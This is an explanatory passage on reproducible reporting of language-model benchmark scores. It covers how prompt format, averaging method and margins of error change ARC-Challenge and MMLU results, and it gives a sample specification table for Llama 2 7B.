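Gu and colleagues collected published ARC-Challenge scores for Llama 2 7B from six sources and found values from 43.2 to 53.7 per cent. A benchmark's name and the number of solved examples are therefore not enough to reproduce a score. Biderman and colleagues ask researchers to publish their code and exact prompts, along with the scoring rule, the method of extracting written answers, and how much they adjusted the prompt and for which models. Researchers who use the harness can share most of this with a single configuration file and the software's version number. Changing two lines of such a file switches ARC from the cloze format to letters.

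Experts disagree about how to average MMLU scores, a detail that few reports mention. Biderman and colleagues say that the correct score is the average over all questions, while OLMES averages the 57 subject scores. The two averages differed by up to 1.6 points in Gu and colleagues' tests.

A report should also give the statistical uncertainty. Biderman and colleagues' margins of error are about 2.8 points on ARC-Challenge and 0.8 on MMLU, which has far more questions. These margins account only for chance in which questions are in the test, not for the choice of format, which changed Mistral 7B's ARC-Challenge score by 22 points in the same study.

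A full specification is not long. This one covers the score of 54.2 per cent that Gu and colleagues report for Llama 2 7B:

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2 7B, base version, at its default numerical precision |
| Questions | All 1,172 in the ARC-Challenge test set |
| Solved examples | Five fixed examples from the training set, in a fixed order, with a blank line between them |
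| Prompt | "Question:" and the question, then "Answer:" on a new line |
| Text scored | A space and the full text of each option |
| Option's score | Its log-likelihood after the prompt, minus its log-likelihood after "Answer:" alone |
| Maximum input | 2,048 tokens, including the option |
| Result | Percentage of questions on which the right option scores highest: 54.2 |
| Margin of error | About 2.9 points either way, calculated from the number of questions |
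| Other format tried | Letters, 52.6 per cent; the higher score counts |
| Code and data | The prompts, examples and code released with OLMES |

Repeating a result exactly also requires the same software version and hardware. Gu and colleagues note that batch size and processor type can change the answer when two options are nearly tied.
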